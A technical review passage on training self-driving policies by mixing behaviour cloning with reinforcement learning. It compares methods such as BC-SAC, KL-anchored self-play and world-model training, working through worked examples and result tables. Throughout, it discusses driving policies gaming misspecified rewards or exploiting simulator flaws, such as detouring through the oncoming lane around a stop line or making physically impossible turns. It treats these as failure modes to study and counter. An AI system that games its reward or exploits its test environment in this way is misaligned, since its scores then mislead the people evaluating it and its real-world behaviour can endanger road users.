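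The learned reward can also encourage the policy to prolong or shorten an episode, a bias that Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) set out to remove in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that always-positive rewards encourage the policy to survive as long as possible, while always-negative rewards encourage it to finish early. Suppose a car loses 0.5 points at every step and has 50 steps left. If a crash ends the episode, crashing now saves it about 25 points, even if no human in the recordings ever crashed. The paper's remedy is a reward that can be positive or negative.

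### What a human label rules out

When every training situation has a recorded answer, a policy scores best by giving that answer. A shortcut can help it find the answer, but the policy gains nothing by doing something else. A PilotNet network with a MAPA score of 100%, for example, takes the same position in the lane as the human in the recording. In RL, a policy can score higher than it would by driving like a human. Sisask and colleagues' policy earned more reward by using the oncoming lane to drive around a stop line than by waiting as a human would, so training could lead it to a manoeuvre that no driver had shown it.

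This limit comes from the objective, not the training algorithm. *Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini et al., 2021) used policy gradients, a standard RL technique, to train a policy in a log-replay simulator, but the loss measured only the distance from the human's recorded position. A detour through the oncoming lane would have raised that loss. Staying near the recorded path also kept the car where the simulator was most accurate.

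The policy from Scheel and colleagues needed 260 interventions per 1,000 simulated miles. A plain clone needed 3,091, and a clone trained on artificially displaced positions needed 567. Blocking the training signals between steps, as Yadav and colleagues recommend, raised the policy's number to 341. The two findings may be compatible, because Yadav and colleagues saw the drawback of unblocked signals when the policy replanned at different intervals than in training. Scheel and colleagues also used their policy to drive a real car on a private test track, where it handled a junction with traffic lights.

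Some imitation learning methods add penalties that aren't based on human driving, and a policy can learn to exploit these. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted openpilot with a DAgger-style method in reconstructed street scenes. Where the automatic teacher could not provide a path, the method penalised plans that passed too close to obstacles or the edge of the road. A policy could avoid this penalty by braking before it reached the obstacle, so the method let the penalty shift the planned path only sideways, which removed the incentive to slow down.

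The number of test scenes that scored zero fell from 247 out of 433 to about 35. Most zero scores came from the car leaving the road or its route, or hitting something. But this training didn't teach the car to slow down, a choice that suits log replay, according to the paper. Speed control depended on openpilot's existing estimate of the vehicle ahead and a set of rules. When the researchers stopped using that estimate to limit speed, zero scores from running into the vehicle ahead rose from 15 to 76.

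Human labels limit what a policy does in training, but not how much harm it does on the road. Without the simulator's cue, the car no longer corrects its drift and can cross into oncoming traffic, just as a car that learned to drive in the oncoming lane would. The fault can also be harder to spot. Someone watching a simulated drive may notice a car going around a stop line, but the PilotNet networks that exploited the cue looked like good human drivers. Comparing their paths with the human's would not have exposed the fault either, because they matched those paths more closely than a network that didn't use the cue would.

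## Combining behaviour cloning with soft actor-critic

BC-SAC, which Lu and colleagues developed at Waymo and Google, trains one policy on both human recordings and a simulated reward. As far as they know, it was the first method of this kind to use a large amount of real human driving. It failed less often than competing methods in difficult scenes, but they tested it in the same simulator they had trained it in.

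### How soft actor-critic learns

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an RL algorithm with two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic, written Q(s,a), estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the policy.

The algorithm stores every simulated step in a buffer and reuses it several times. A stored step consists of a situation s, an action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. From these the algorithm calculates a target y and moves Q(s,a) closer to it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the target as

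$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{j\in\{1,2\}}\bar Q_j(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right)$$

Here a′ is an action that the current policy picks in s′, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of two critics. Suppose a car brakes without penalty, so r is 0, and the two copies give values of −0.4 and −0.6 for a′ in s′. With γ = 0.92, and leaving out the last term, the target is 0.92 × (−0.6), or about −0.55. Over many updates, the penalty for a crash spreads back to the decisions that led to it.

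SAC uses two critics to counter the optimiser's curse. The actor is trained to choose actions with a high estimated value, so it tends to choose ones that a critic overestimates. Taking the lower of the two estimates offsets this, but it does not help against simulator errors. For example, if the collision check misses a crash, both critics learn that the crash was harmless.

The actor maximises

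$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\right]$$

The entropy H is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, and α sets the weight of this entropy bonus. The bonus keeps the policy trying alternatives, which helps it find exploits as well as better driving.

Lu and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.92. If the policy acts 15 times a second, which is the rate of their recordings, a crash one second away counts 29% as much as a crash now, and a crash two seconds away counts 8% as much. The policy therefore learns mostly about immediate danger from the reward.

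### Where the human term acts

BC-SAC leaves the critic's update alone and adds the behaviour-cloning objective to the actor's:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{SAC}}(\pi) + \lambda\, J_{\text{BC}}(\pi)$$

J_SAC is the actor objective above, averaged over situations from simulated drives, which Lu and colleagues write with α equal to 1. J_BC is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the human drivers' actions in the recordings. The weight λ sets how much the recordings count. In practice, the team alternated between the two objectives, with one imitation update for every eight RL updates.

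The red-light example from earlier shows when the human term wins. Waiting earned 0.9 in simulation, option B (the path that the rule checker misses) earned 1.0, and no human driver chose B. Write w_sim for the share of its simulated moments that the policy spends at this light, and w_rec for the light's share of the recordings. Leaving out the entropy bonus, the gradient for B is

$$0.1\,w_{\text{sim}}\,p(1-p) \;-\; \lambda\,w_{\text{rec}}\,p$$

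where p is the probability of B. If the two shares are equal, any λ above 0.1 pushes B towards zero, but with λ = 0.05 its probability settles at 50%. If the policy reaches the light ten times as often as the human drivers did, only a λ above 1 is sure to remove B. And if the recordings contain no such light, the second term vanishes and B takes over as it would under plain RL.

A neural network carries over some of what it learned from similar scenes, so in practice the human influence fades gradually. Lu and colleagues present the shift towards reward as the method's main advantage, because the policy can still learn to avoid a collision in a situation that no human recorded. But in log replay, the traffic becomes less believable the further the car gets from its recorded path, so the reward has the most influence where the simulator is least reliable. The team relies on the cloning term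 to keep the policy from straying that far.

Of the several values of λ tested, one that balanced the two objectives worked best. The failure rates used to choose λ also came from the simulator, so an exploit that lowered them would have favoured a smaller λ.

### A reward with two parts

The reward penalises getting too close to other vehicles and to the edge of the road:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\; 0)$$

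$$R_{\text{off-road}} = \mathrm{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\; -2,\; 0)$$

The first distance, d_car, is the gap in metres to the nearest other vehicle. The second, d_edge, is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The "clip" function keeps the result between −2 and 0. A car that passes 40 cm from a parked van loses 0.6 points per step. A car half a metre inside the edge loses 0.5, and a car half a metre beyond it loses 1.5.

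The total reward is never above zero, and a car can earn this maximum by standing still in an empty lane or running a red light through an empty junction. The formulas also omit speed, so in a single step they penalise scraping a parked car as much as hitting it at 50 km/h.

By itself, this reward would be badly misspecified. Lu and colleagues could keep it simple because the recordings supply what it leaves out, such as moving with the traffic, stopping at lights and choosing a lane. They also tested a version that subtracted one point for each collision or departure from the road, with no penalty beforehand, and it led to more collisions and more departures. Adding a small reward for progress made the car drive noticeably further without much harm to safety, but a large one made the policy worse.

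### The recordings and the rival methods

The human data come from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. In the simulator, a bicycle model moves the policy's car among replayed traffic.

Most city driving is uneventful, so the team also ranked scenes by difficulty. They trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labelled examples to predict whether one of Waymo's own planners would crash or nearly crash in a scene. They then took the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a separate collection of four million segments. The hardest 1% provided 40,000 segments for training and 1,200 for testing.

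Three other methods used the same training data: plain BC, plain SAC with the two-part reward, and MGAIL, a kind of adversarial imitation. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues developed this version of MGAIL at Waymo in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022). MGAIL's policy minimises the average of −log D(s), where D(s) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that situation s comes from a human drive.

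Ordinary adversarial imitation learns by trial and error which actions lead to human-looking situations. MGAIL computes this directly, because the car's simulated movement is a differentiable formula that lets training trace how an early action changes a later situation. Bronstein and colleagues also added a cloning loss, which improved the driving. MGAIL trains in closed loop, as SAC does, but has no explicit penalty for a collision.

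The comparison with plain BC is slightly uneven because the BC model chose among 217 fixed combinations of steering and acceleration, while BC-SAC produced continuous values. Part of the difference in their results could therefore come from the output format.

### Failure rates in hard and ordinary scenes

All four methods did best overall when trained on the hardest 10% of segments. The table gives the percentage of test segments in which each of these policies collided or left the road, averaged over three training runs. Route progress is the distance a policy covered on the full test set, as a percentage of the distance the human driver covered.

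| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97 |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88 |

Lu and colleagues report that BC-SAC reduces failures on the most difficult scenes by over 38% compared with imitation alone. The imitation baseline for that figure is MGAIL, which has a failure rate of 4.21%, against 2.59% for BC-SAC. In a test set of 1,200 segments, that is about 31 failures instead of 51. The reduction is 40% compared with plain SAC and 55% compared with plain BC.

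BC-SAC also drove a shorter distance, so it had fewer chances to hit something in ten seconds. If its progress on the hardest scenes matched its overall progress, its failure rate per mile would be about 32% lower than MGAIL's.

MGAIL did better on the full test set (2.45% against 2.81%). This difference is about as large as the typical variation between training runs, but MGAIL's lead was clearer when both methods trained on all the data (2.48% against 3.35%).

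The full test set should be easier than the hardest half of the scenes, and among policies trained on all the data, BC and MGAIL did fail less often on it. But the two methods that used RL failed more often, with rates rising from 4.12% to 6.66% for SAC and from 2.64% to 3.35% for BC-SAC. The two test sets come from different collections, but that alone would not explain why the failure rates moved in opposite directions. Perhaps the RL policies failed in ordinary traffic because they drove unlike the recorded car, which matters a lot when other road users can't react.

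BC-SAC seems to need fewer recordings than BC. When training used only the hardest 1% of segments, BC's failure rate on the hardest scenes rose from 5.79% to 7.66%, while BC-SAC's rose from 2.59% to 3.61%. However, BC-SAC's progress fell to 75% and varied a lot between runs.

### Swerves, slow driving and collisions from behind

SAC alone often chose the most extreme steering and acceleration available. It swerved more than human drivers, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% of the distance. Most of this looks like reward misspecification, because the two-part reward would not penalise rough or slow driving even in a perfect simulator. The physics may have contributed, since a plain bicycle model doesn't limit tyre grip. With the cloning term, the distribution of actions looked much like that of human drivers.

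Log replay is one possible reason SAC moved at all, when standing still could earn the maximum reward. A car that falls behind its recorded position may be hit by the recorded car behind it, so the collision penalty also discourages driving too slowly. Replay can therefore keep a policy close to the human's timing without any imitation term.

Lu and colleagues sorted 80 failures from difficult scenes by cause, 40 for each of two methods.

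| Cause of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping an object while passing it | 8 | 16 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Leaving the road | 2 | 8 |
| Collision after running a red light | 1 | 2 |
| Collision after a bad merge or in the wrong lane | 7 | 0 |
| Replayed vehicle hits a car that has left its recorded path | 15 | 6 |

BC-SAC clipped objects and left the road less often, and its reward penalises both mistakes. Its seven lane failures are consistent with the reward not covering traffic rules, which the policy could learn only from the recordings.

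In 15 of 40 BC-SAC failures, the largest group, another vehicle ran into the policy's car because the policy had driven it away from the recorded car's position. BC-SAC failed less often than MGAIL, so comparing the methods requires multiplying each one's share of these collisions by its failure rate. On the hardest 1% of scenes, this gives a rough estimate of 1.0% of scenes for BC-SAC and 0.6% for MGAIL. For all other causes together, the estimates are 1.6% and 3.6%. Without these collisions, BC-SAC's failure rate would be about 55% lower than MGAIL's, rather than 38% lower, though 40 failures per method are too few for precise figures.

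Whether to leave out collisions in which a replayed car hits the policy's car depends on what a real driver would have done. If the policy slowed a little earlier than the recorded human did, a real driver behind it would normally brake too, so the replay caused the collision. If the policy stopped in the middle of a junction for no reason, it is partly responsible even though the other car hit it.

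*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), a research framework from the car-parts supplier Valeo, applies a fixed rule under which a car is not at fault if it is hit on its rear bumper or while standing still. By that rule, about a third of the collisions of both plain SAC and the framework's own BC-SAC policy were not the policy's fault. For a plain clone, which drove more slowly than the human drivers, the share was two thirds. Unfair collisions in log replay are therefore not unique to RL. The rule is lenient, though, because it would also excuse the unexplained stop in the junction.

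These collisions are the opposite of exploitation, because the replay may make the policy look worse than it is. A sample of failures can contain only simulator errors that make the policy look worse. If the policy had merged into a gap that a real driver would have closed, or cornered faster than real tyres allow, the simulator would have counted the drive as a success. To find such cases, someone would have to look through successful drives or run the policy in a different simulator.

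### One simulator for training and testing

The team put all segments from one vehicle on one day into either the training set or the test set, so the policy could not score well by remembering a scene. But the physics, the replayed traffic and the collision checks were the same in both sets, so an exploit that works on any street would also lower the failure rate on new scenes.

RL can also overfit to the simulated road users, as Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) found in *Waymax* when they tested several imitation and RL algorithms. For example, if the simulated cars always brake for whatever is in front of them, a policy could learn to rely on that.

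BC-SAC, by contrast, trained with traffic that never makes room, so it could not have learned this habit. It could still have learned that other drivers never react unexpectedly to what it does. Lu and colleagues name the lack of such reactions as a limitation and suggest reactive traffic for future work, but that would bring other faults. According to Charraut and colleagues, Waymax's reactive cars drive straight on when their recorded path ends, whatever the shape of the road, and some parked cars start to move.

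The imitation term is also limited, because it trains the policy only on recorded situations. If the policy reaches a new situation in simulation, the objective does not directly penalise it for driving unlike a human there. Other methods apply a penalty in the situations the policy reaches in simulation. *SoftCTRL* (2024), for example, does this by keeping a SAC policy close to an imitation policy.

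### Later tests of the recipe

Charraut and colleagues rebuilt BC-SAC in their extended version of Waymax and kept the schedule of one imitation update for every eight RL updates. Plain SAC collided in 1.74% of scenes, compared with 2.16% for BC-SAC and 13.14% for BC. They had put most of their tuning effort into SAC, so this is weak evidence that adding imitation makes SAC worse.

Their standard reward also differed from Lu and colleagues'. It penalised red-light violations and leaving the route, and it rewarded progress, so it covered much of what the policy had learned from recordings in the original experiment. When they trained SAC with only penalties for safety violations, the policy's progress fell from 165% of the human distance to 79%. (A policy can exceed 100% by driving on where the human stopped or slowed down.) Imitation may thus matter less when the reward covers more of the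 task.

The cloning term did not make the driving smoother in this test. By the framework's comfort measure, SAC and BC-SAC were each comfortable in 53% of drives, compared with 80% for the human drivers and 93% for the clone. Lu and colleagues, however, found that BC-SAC acted much like the recorded drivers. The difference suggests that the benefit depends on the weight and tuning of the cloning term.

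In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) argue that adding RL to imitation helps because of an imitation gap, which arises when the human driver perceives things that the policy cannot. In their maze example, the expert always sees the goal but the learner sees only its immediate surroundings. The expert walks straight to the goal, so its demonstrations never show how to search for it, and the clone never learns to search. Similarly, a cloned car could copy a human's speed in fog without seeing as far ahead as the human did.

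They then trained policies in Waymax with BC plus a simple penalty for collisions and leaving the road, using PPO, another standard RL algorithm, instead of SAC. With a full view of the scene, the share of drives with a collision fell from 22.2% to 21.2%, and the share that left the road from 7.8% to 6.7%. When the view was limited to four metres around the vehicle, the combination reduced road departures much more, from 7.2% to 4.3%, but made almost no difference to collisions.

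If the imitation gap were the main reason for the improvement, a narrower view should have increased the benefit for both kinds of failure. It did so only for road departures, not for collisions. RL also gives the policy practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which would help even with perfect vision. Grislain and colleagues did observe behaviour that fits their account, such as hard braking when a vehicle or road edge suddenly came into view. Human drivers had seen the same things earlier and slowed gently.

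*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) shows what happens without the cloning term. Its method fed the internal features of an imitation-trained network into a SAC policy, so human data affected how the policy represented a scene, but no term rewarded it for acting like a human. The reward used Lu and colleagues' collision and off-road formulas and added terms for progress, smoothness and reaching the goal. The policy gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step in which it touched another vehicle.

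In reactive traffic, this policy reached its goal in 58% of scenes, compared with 51% for the imitation policy, and it almost never got stuck. But it collided in 27% of scenes, compared with 12% for the imitation policy, and left the road in 14%, compared with 4%. The large reward for arriving might explain this riskier driving, although Zhou and colleagues found that weighting the two safety terms five times as heavily did not reduce collisions. Either way, the two safety terms were not enough to make the car safe without a term for human-like actions.

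*DAP* (2025) keeps the cloning term but weights each recorded action by the critic's estimate of how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. This could keep the policy from copying human mistakes. It also gives the simulator some influence over the imitation, because a critic trained on faulty simulated rewards may undervalue good human driving.

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) make the most controlled comparison in *DriveMLP*. They trained the same small network in several ways and tested it on nuPlan. All the closed-loop training used log replay, so other cars behave differently in the reactive-traffic test than in training. Scores are out of 100.

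| Training | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 54 | 32 |
| BC combined with RL (PPO) | 77 | 78 |
| RL with a reward for staying near the human path | 90 | 87 |

The combined method scored about the same in reactive and non-reactive traffic, so there is no sign that it relied on cars that never react. The test could miss this, though, because reactive cars also brake to avoid collisions, which makes some scenes easier. The clone's score is unusually low, and imitation planners with more elaborate networks scored 77 to 83 in reactive traffic, about as well as the combined method or better.

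The best result came from RL that rewarded the car for staying close to the human driver's recorded position and speed at every step of its own simulated drive. Canevaro and colleagues ended a drive early if the car crashed, left the road or strayed too far from the recorded speed, because the replayed traffic would no longer fit the scene. When they removed the limit on straying from the recorded speed, the score in reactive traffic fell from 87 to 84.

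## Other ways to hold reinforcement learning near human driving

BC-SAC's cloning term trains the policy only on recorded situations, so it influences the policy less as the simulated car moves away from them. Developers can instead clone a policy from human recordings and freeze it as an anchor policy. They then train a second policy by RL and penalise it wherever its action probabilities differ from the anchor's. The anchor produces probabilities for any situation, so the penalty also applies outside the recorded ones.

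### The anchor at a red light

The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence. For a policy π and an anchor τ in one situation, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The divergence grows as π favours actions unlikely under τ. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard objective, which subtracts λ times this divergence from the reward at every step. Some driving methods swap the two policies and use KL(τ‖π), which behaves quite differently.

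In the red-light example, option B, the path that the rule checker misses, earned 0.1 more in simulation than waiting. Suppose that the anchor gives B a probability q of 0.1%. RL with a KL(π‖τ) penalty has an exact solution, which *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) states for whole sequences of decisions. For this single choice, the probability p of B satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{0.1/\lambda}$$

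The anchor's odds for B are multiplied by a factor that depends only on the gain of 0.1 and the weight λ. With KL(τ‖π), training settles where

$$0.1\,p(1-p)=\lambda\,(p-q)$$

The left side is the policy gradient from the original example. The right side is the pull of behaviour cloning, with the anchor's probability in place of the human drivers'. Minimising KL(τ‖π) therefore means cloning the anchor in the situations the RL policy reaches.

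| Weight λ | B's probability with KL(policy‖anchor) | B's probability with KL(anchor‖policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 90% |

KL(policy‖anchor) averages over the policy's actions, so it heavily penalizes actions that the anchor almost never takes. If the anchor gave B no probability, the penalty for ever choosing B would be infinite. KL(anchor‖policy) averages over the anchor's actions, so it mainly keeps some of the policy's probability on the human-like action and has little effect on where the rest goes. Under this second penalty with λ = 0.05, the policy would still choose B about 50% of the time even if the anchor never did.

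A large enough gain in reward outweighs either penalty. With KL(policy‖anchor), B becomes more likely than waiting once its reward is more than 6.9λ higher. Making B a thousand times less likely under the anchor, at one in a million, would only double that threshold to 13.8λ. Raising λ is more effective, but it also suppresses good departures from human driving, because an exploit and a real improvement get the same penalty if they are equally unlikely under the anchor.

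The anchor does remove one weakness of BC-SAC, where a policy that reached the red light ten times as often as human drivers needed a cloning weight ten times as large. With an anchor, the policy receives both the reward and the penalty on every visit, so the balance between them doesn't depend on how often it reaches the light.

A longer exploit can also incur a larger total penalty. If a detour around the stop line took 20 decisions and the anchor gave each a probability of 0.1%, the policy would be penalized 20 times. But once the car is in the oncoming lane, the anchor may also drive straight ahead, and the remaining decisions would then add no penalty.

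### Anchors far from their data

The anchor is itself trained by imitation, so its probabilities are unreliable in situations unlike those in its training recordings. Rudner and colleagues studied anchors that output a Gaussian distribution over continuous actions. Away from the demonstrations, the predicted spread shrank towards zero when it should have grown, so the anchors put almost all their probability on a narrow range of actions that nobody had demonstrated.

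The penalty then becomes very large because it includes the squared difference between the two policies' average actions, divided by twice the anchor's variance. If the policy steers two degrees away from an anchor whose standard deviation is one degree, this term is 2, but if the standard deviation shrinks to a tenth of a degree, the term is 200. Rudner and colleagues found that such penalties made learning slow and unstable in simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. They fixed this by using anchors that become more uncertain farther from the demonstrations.

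For driving, that remedy has a drawback. An anchor that is properly uncertain in a strange situation spreads its probability over many actions, so the KL penalty for choosing a bad one is small, and these are often the situations in which nobody has checked the simulator. In a related theoretical paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that a KL penalty does not reliably control an advanced RL agent if the anchor is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. They consider today's systems too weak to fail in exactly this way, though an experiment with a language model gave their theory some support.

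### Anchored self-play before 2026

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, used an anchor to make self-play policies drive more like people, a method they call human-regularised PPO. They cloned the anchor from 200 recorded scenes, about 30 minutes of driving, then trained a policy by self-play in the same scenes with a KL(anchor‖policy) penalty. A car earned one point for reaching its destination. It lost no points for crashing, but the simulator removed it from the scene, so it could no longer earn the point.

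They tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes. The table gives percentages of simulated cars.

| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions in log replay | Off-road in log replay | Reached destination in log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone (the anchor) | 14.1 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 44.0 |
| Self-play without anchor | 8.9 | 27.3 | 7.0 | 67.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 6.4 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 76.3 |

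The self-play policy trained without an anchor collided three times as often when recorded human drivers replaced the copies of itself. Some of these collisions were probably unavoidable, because replayed cars do not brake to avoid a crash. But the anchored policy faced the same recordings and collided about half as often, though it left the road slightly more often.

The anchor policy drove poorly, and RL corrected some of its faults. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed recorded human actions in the simulator, even those took cars off the road in more than 12% of cases. The anchored policies went off the road in only 2 to 4% of cases on the training scenes.

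*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small clone with a large imitation model that sees the whole scene, while each simulated driver sees only its surroundings. It used KL(policy‖anchor) and also added the logarithm of the imitation model's probability for each chosen action to the reward. In the red-light example, this extra reward alone would make waiting the better choice at any weight above about 0.0145.

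SPACeR was designed to produce realistic traffic for testing other policies. Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge scores how closely simulated road users match recorded ones in speed, spacing and position on the road, with 1 as the maximum. SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play without an anchor and 0.716 for human-regularised PPO. CAT-K, the imitation model that served as SPACeR's anchor, scored 0.766 but ran about a tenth as fast as SPACeR. Pedestrians and cyclists in the main experiments followed their recordings, so some of the human influence may have come from them.

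### Thirty minutes of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the 2024 method and named it spiced self-play. The policies trained for 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, compared with 140 million in the earlier work. A training run takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. It has no terms for keeping a distance, yielding or choosing the right lane, whereas Gigaflow needed nine tuned reward terms. The penalty is again KL(anchor‖policy), with a weight of 0.075. It is in the training loss, not the reward, so the policy isn't rewarded for reaching situations where the penalty is small.

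In the main test, one car drove among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes. A collision counted as the car's fault if the car was moving towards a vehicle ahead of it. The comparison includes SMART, an imitation model evaluated after further closed-loop training. All results are percentages of scenes.

| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
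| SMART | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Self-play without anchor | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

An anchor from 30 minutes of driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and using 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. But the anchored policy left the road more than twice as often as the unanchored one. The share of scenes in which the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road therefore rose only from 96.7% to 96.8%.

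The 30 minutes cover only the driving the anchor learned from. Self-play also took its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, totaling 125 hours. Adding scenes reduced collisions more than adding the anchor did. On a set of 200 difficult scenes, self-play without an anchor had an at-fault collision rate of 46.2% after training on 10 scenes and 4.9% after training on 50,000. Adding the 30-minute anchor lowered those rates to 34.6% and 2.6%.

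### Milder crashes and less haste

The anchor also made crashes less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the car's velocity, a common indicator of injury risk. Serious injury becomes much more likely when the change exceeds 15 mph. That happened in 23.3% of 213 collisions (about 50) without the anchor and 2.0% of 62 (about one) with it. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second (about 33 to 17 mph).

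The paper also reports that the average collision speed fell from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, but the 2.10 figure can't be right if 23.3% of collisions were above 15 mph and 61.6% were above 5 mph. Those percentages imply an average of at least 2.4 metres per second.

Much of the improvement probably came from driving more slowly. Without the anchor, cars finished a scene in 38 steps on average, driving through narrow gaps and swerving around replayed traffic. With it, they took 64 steps and kept more distance. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point earned at step 38 is worth 0.68 and one earned at step 64 is worth 0.53, so finishing sooner gained about 0.16 points. That incentive would exist even in a perfect simulator, so here the anchor mostly corrected a misspecified reward.

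The anchor raised realism on the Sim Agents Challenge measure from 0.680 to 0.725, and more human data did not raise it further. SMART scored higher, at 0.755, but had more collisions than the anchored policies, so resembling human traffic on average does not guarantee safe driving.

### What replayed traffic can hide

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies only against replayed human traffic. These policies had the lowest at-fault collision rates in replay, at 0.2 to 0.3%, but their rates were 0.8 to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. The anchored self-play policies collided in about 0.2% of cases when they drove among their own copies. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that practice with reactive, changing partners makes a policy more robust.

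The result also exposes a problem with the main test. Policies trained on replay would rank best on at-fault collisions in replay, but part of their advantage may come from having learned that other cars never react. Self-play policies could not learn this in training, so replay is a fairer test for them, though still an unrealistic one.

In the 200 difficult scenes, the anchor helped less when the other cars reacted. With replayed traffic, the 3-hour anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.8%. With cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the reduction was only from 3.8% to 3.6%, well within the margin of error. The 30-minute and 30-hour anchors did better in the same traffic, at 2.8% and 2.2%. In replay, the best anchored policies were no longer clearly ahead of SMART. Their rates were 2.1% to 2.8%, and SMART's was 2.7%.

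All these tests used the same simulator as training, so they would not reveal whether the policies exploit its physics. The simulator limits acceleration and sideways sliding, but its published description includes no limit on tyre grip. As described, it lets a car at 36 km/h turn 30 degrees in a tenth of a second. That would require more than 5 g of acceleration, and ordinary tyres can provide about 1 g. The anchor should discourage such turns because humans never make them, but nobody has reported whether the policies use them.

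Cornelisse and colleagues call transfer to real roads an open question, and they do not know how much the result depends on the quality of the anchor. On its own, the 30-minute anchor completed only 37% of the replay scenes without a collision or leaving the road, so RL must have overridden it often. Overriding the anchor is useful when it is about to crash, but RL could also override it to exploit a simulator error that gives enough reward.

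### Starting from a clone

Another approach is to train a policy by cloning human driving and then continue training it by RL. This delays the exploit but does not prevent it, because RL can move the policy away from human driving unless developers add a penalty for departing from it or a reward for staying close. In the original red-light example, a policy that began with a 1% chance of choosing B passed 50% after about 1,080 updates. A clone that began at 0.1% would take about 10,000.

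In an early example from Waymo, *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Peng, Luo and colleagues used the reward to keep RL close to human driving. They first trained a model by imitation to move every road user in a scene. At each step of the RL stage, each road user lost one point for every metre between its position and the recorded one, and was also penalised for collisions. A detour far from the human path would therefore have reduced its reward. Fine-tuning reduced collisions and improved the model's score on the Sim Agents Challenge.

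Peng and colleagues also used the model to control traffic while testing 64 simple driving policies, and found that it estimated the policies' performance more accurately after fine-tuning. They measured accuracy against scores from log replay, which they chose as the most neutral reference available, so greater accuracy here means closer agreement with another simulator.

### A policy with several restraints

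*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a more recent challenge entry from the Korean university KAIST, combined several limits on RL. The challenge was based on AlpaSim, NVIDIA's Gaussian-splatting simulator. The team first trained a policy by imitation to choose among 8,192 paths derived from recorded driving. They then froze its 48.3 million parameters and used PPO to train an add-on about 1% of that size. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 kept the result near the original policy, and training on a batch stopped early if the two versions of the policy drifted too far apart.

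The weight can't be compared directly with those in the red-light table, because the team rescaled the estimated gains in each batch. The fixed list of paths is a firmer limit, since RL can only choose among manoeuvres that recorded drivers made. It can't make the car corner at an impossible speed, for example, but it can still choose an ordinary path at the wrong moment.

The reward encourages progress along the route and penalises collisions, leaving the road and crossing boundaries, but does not penalise running a red light. The labels used to score paths during imitation also leave out traffic lights, and Lim and colleagues warn that the car may run red lights. Only the influence of recorded drivers, who normally stopped, discourages the car from going. The report gives no closed-loop scores from before and after RL, and does not discuss simulator exploitation or tests on a real car.

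### Xiaomi's training in a world model

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes RL with fewer restraints. Xiaomi's world-model team started with an existing driving policy and used PPO to train its action network inside a world model that generates the camera images. The published objective has no penalty for moving away from the original policy, and its entropy bonus encourages the policy to try other actions.

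PPO limits how far each update moves the policy. It removes the incentive to raise an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, before the policy collects new experience. But these increases compound. At 20% per round, an action's probability could rise from 0.1% to 50% in about 34 rounds.

The trained policy collided in 0.4% of 1,000 test scenes, compared with 1.2% for the strongest baseline, and made almost the same progress (84.5% against 84.7%). The scenes were new, but the team built the test with the same world model it had used for training.

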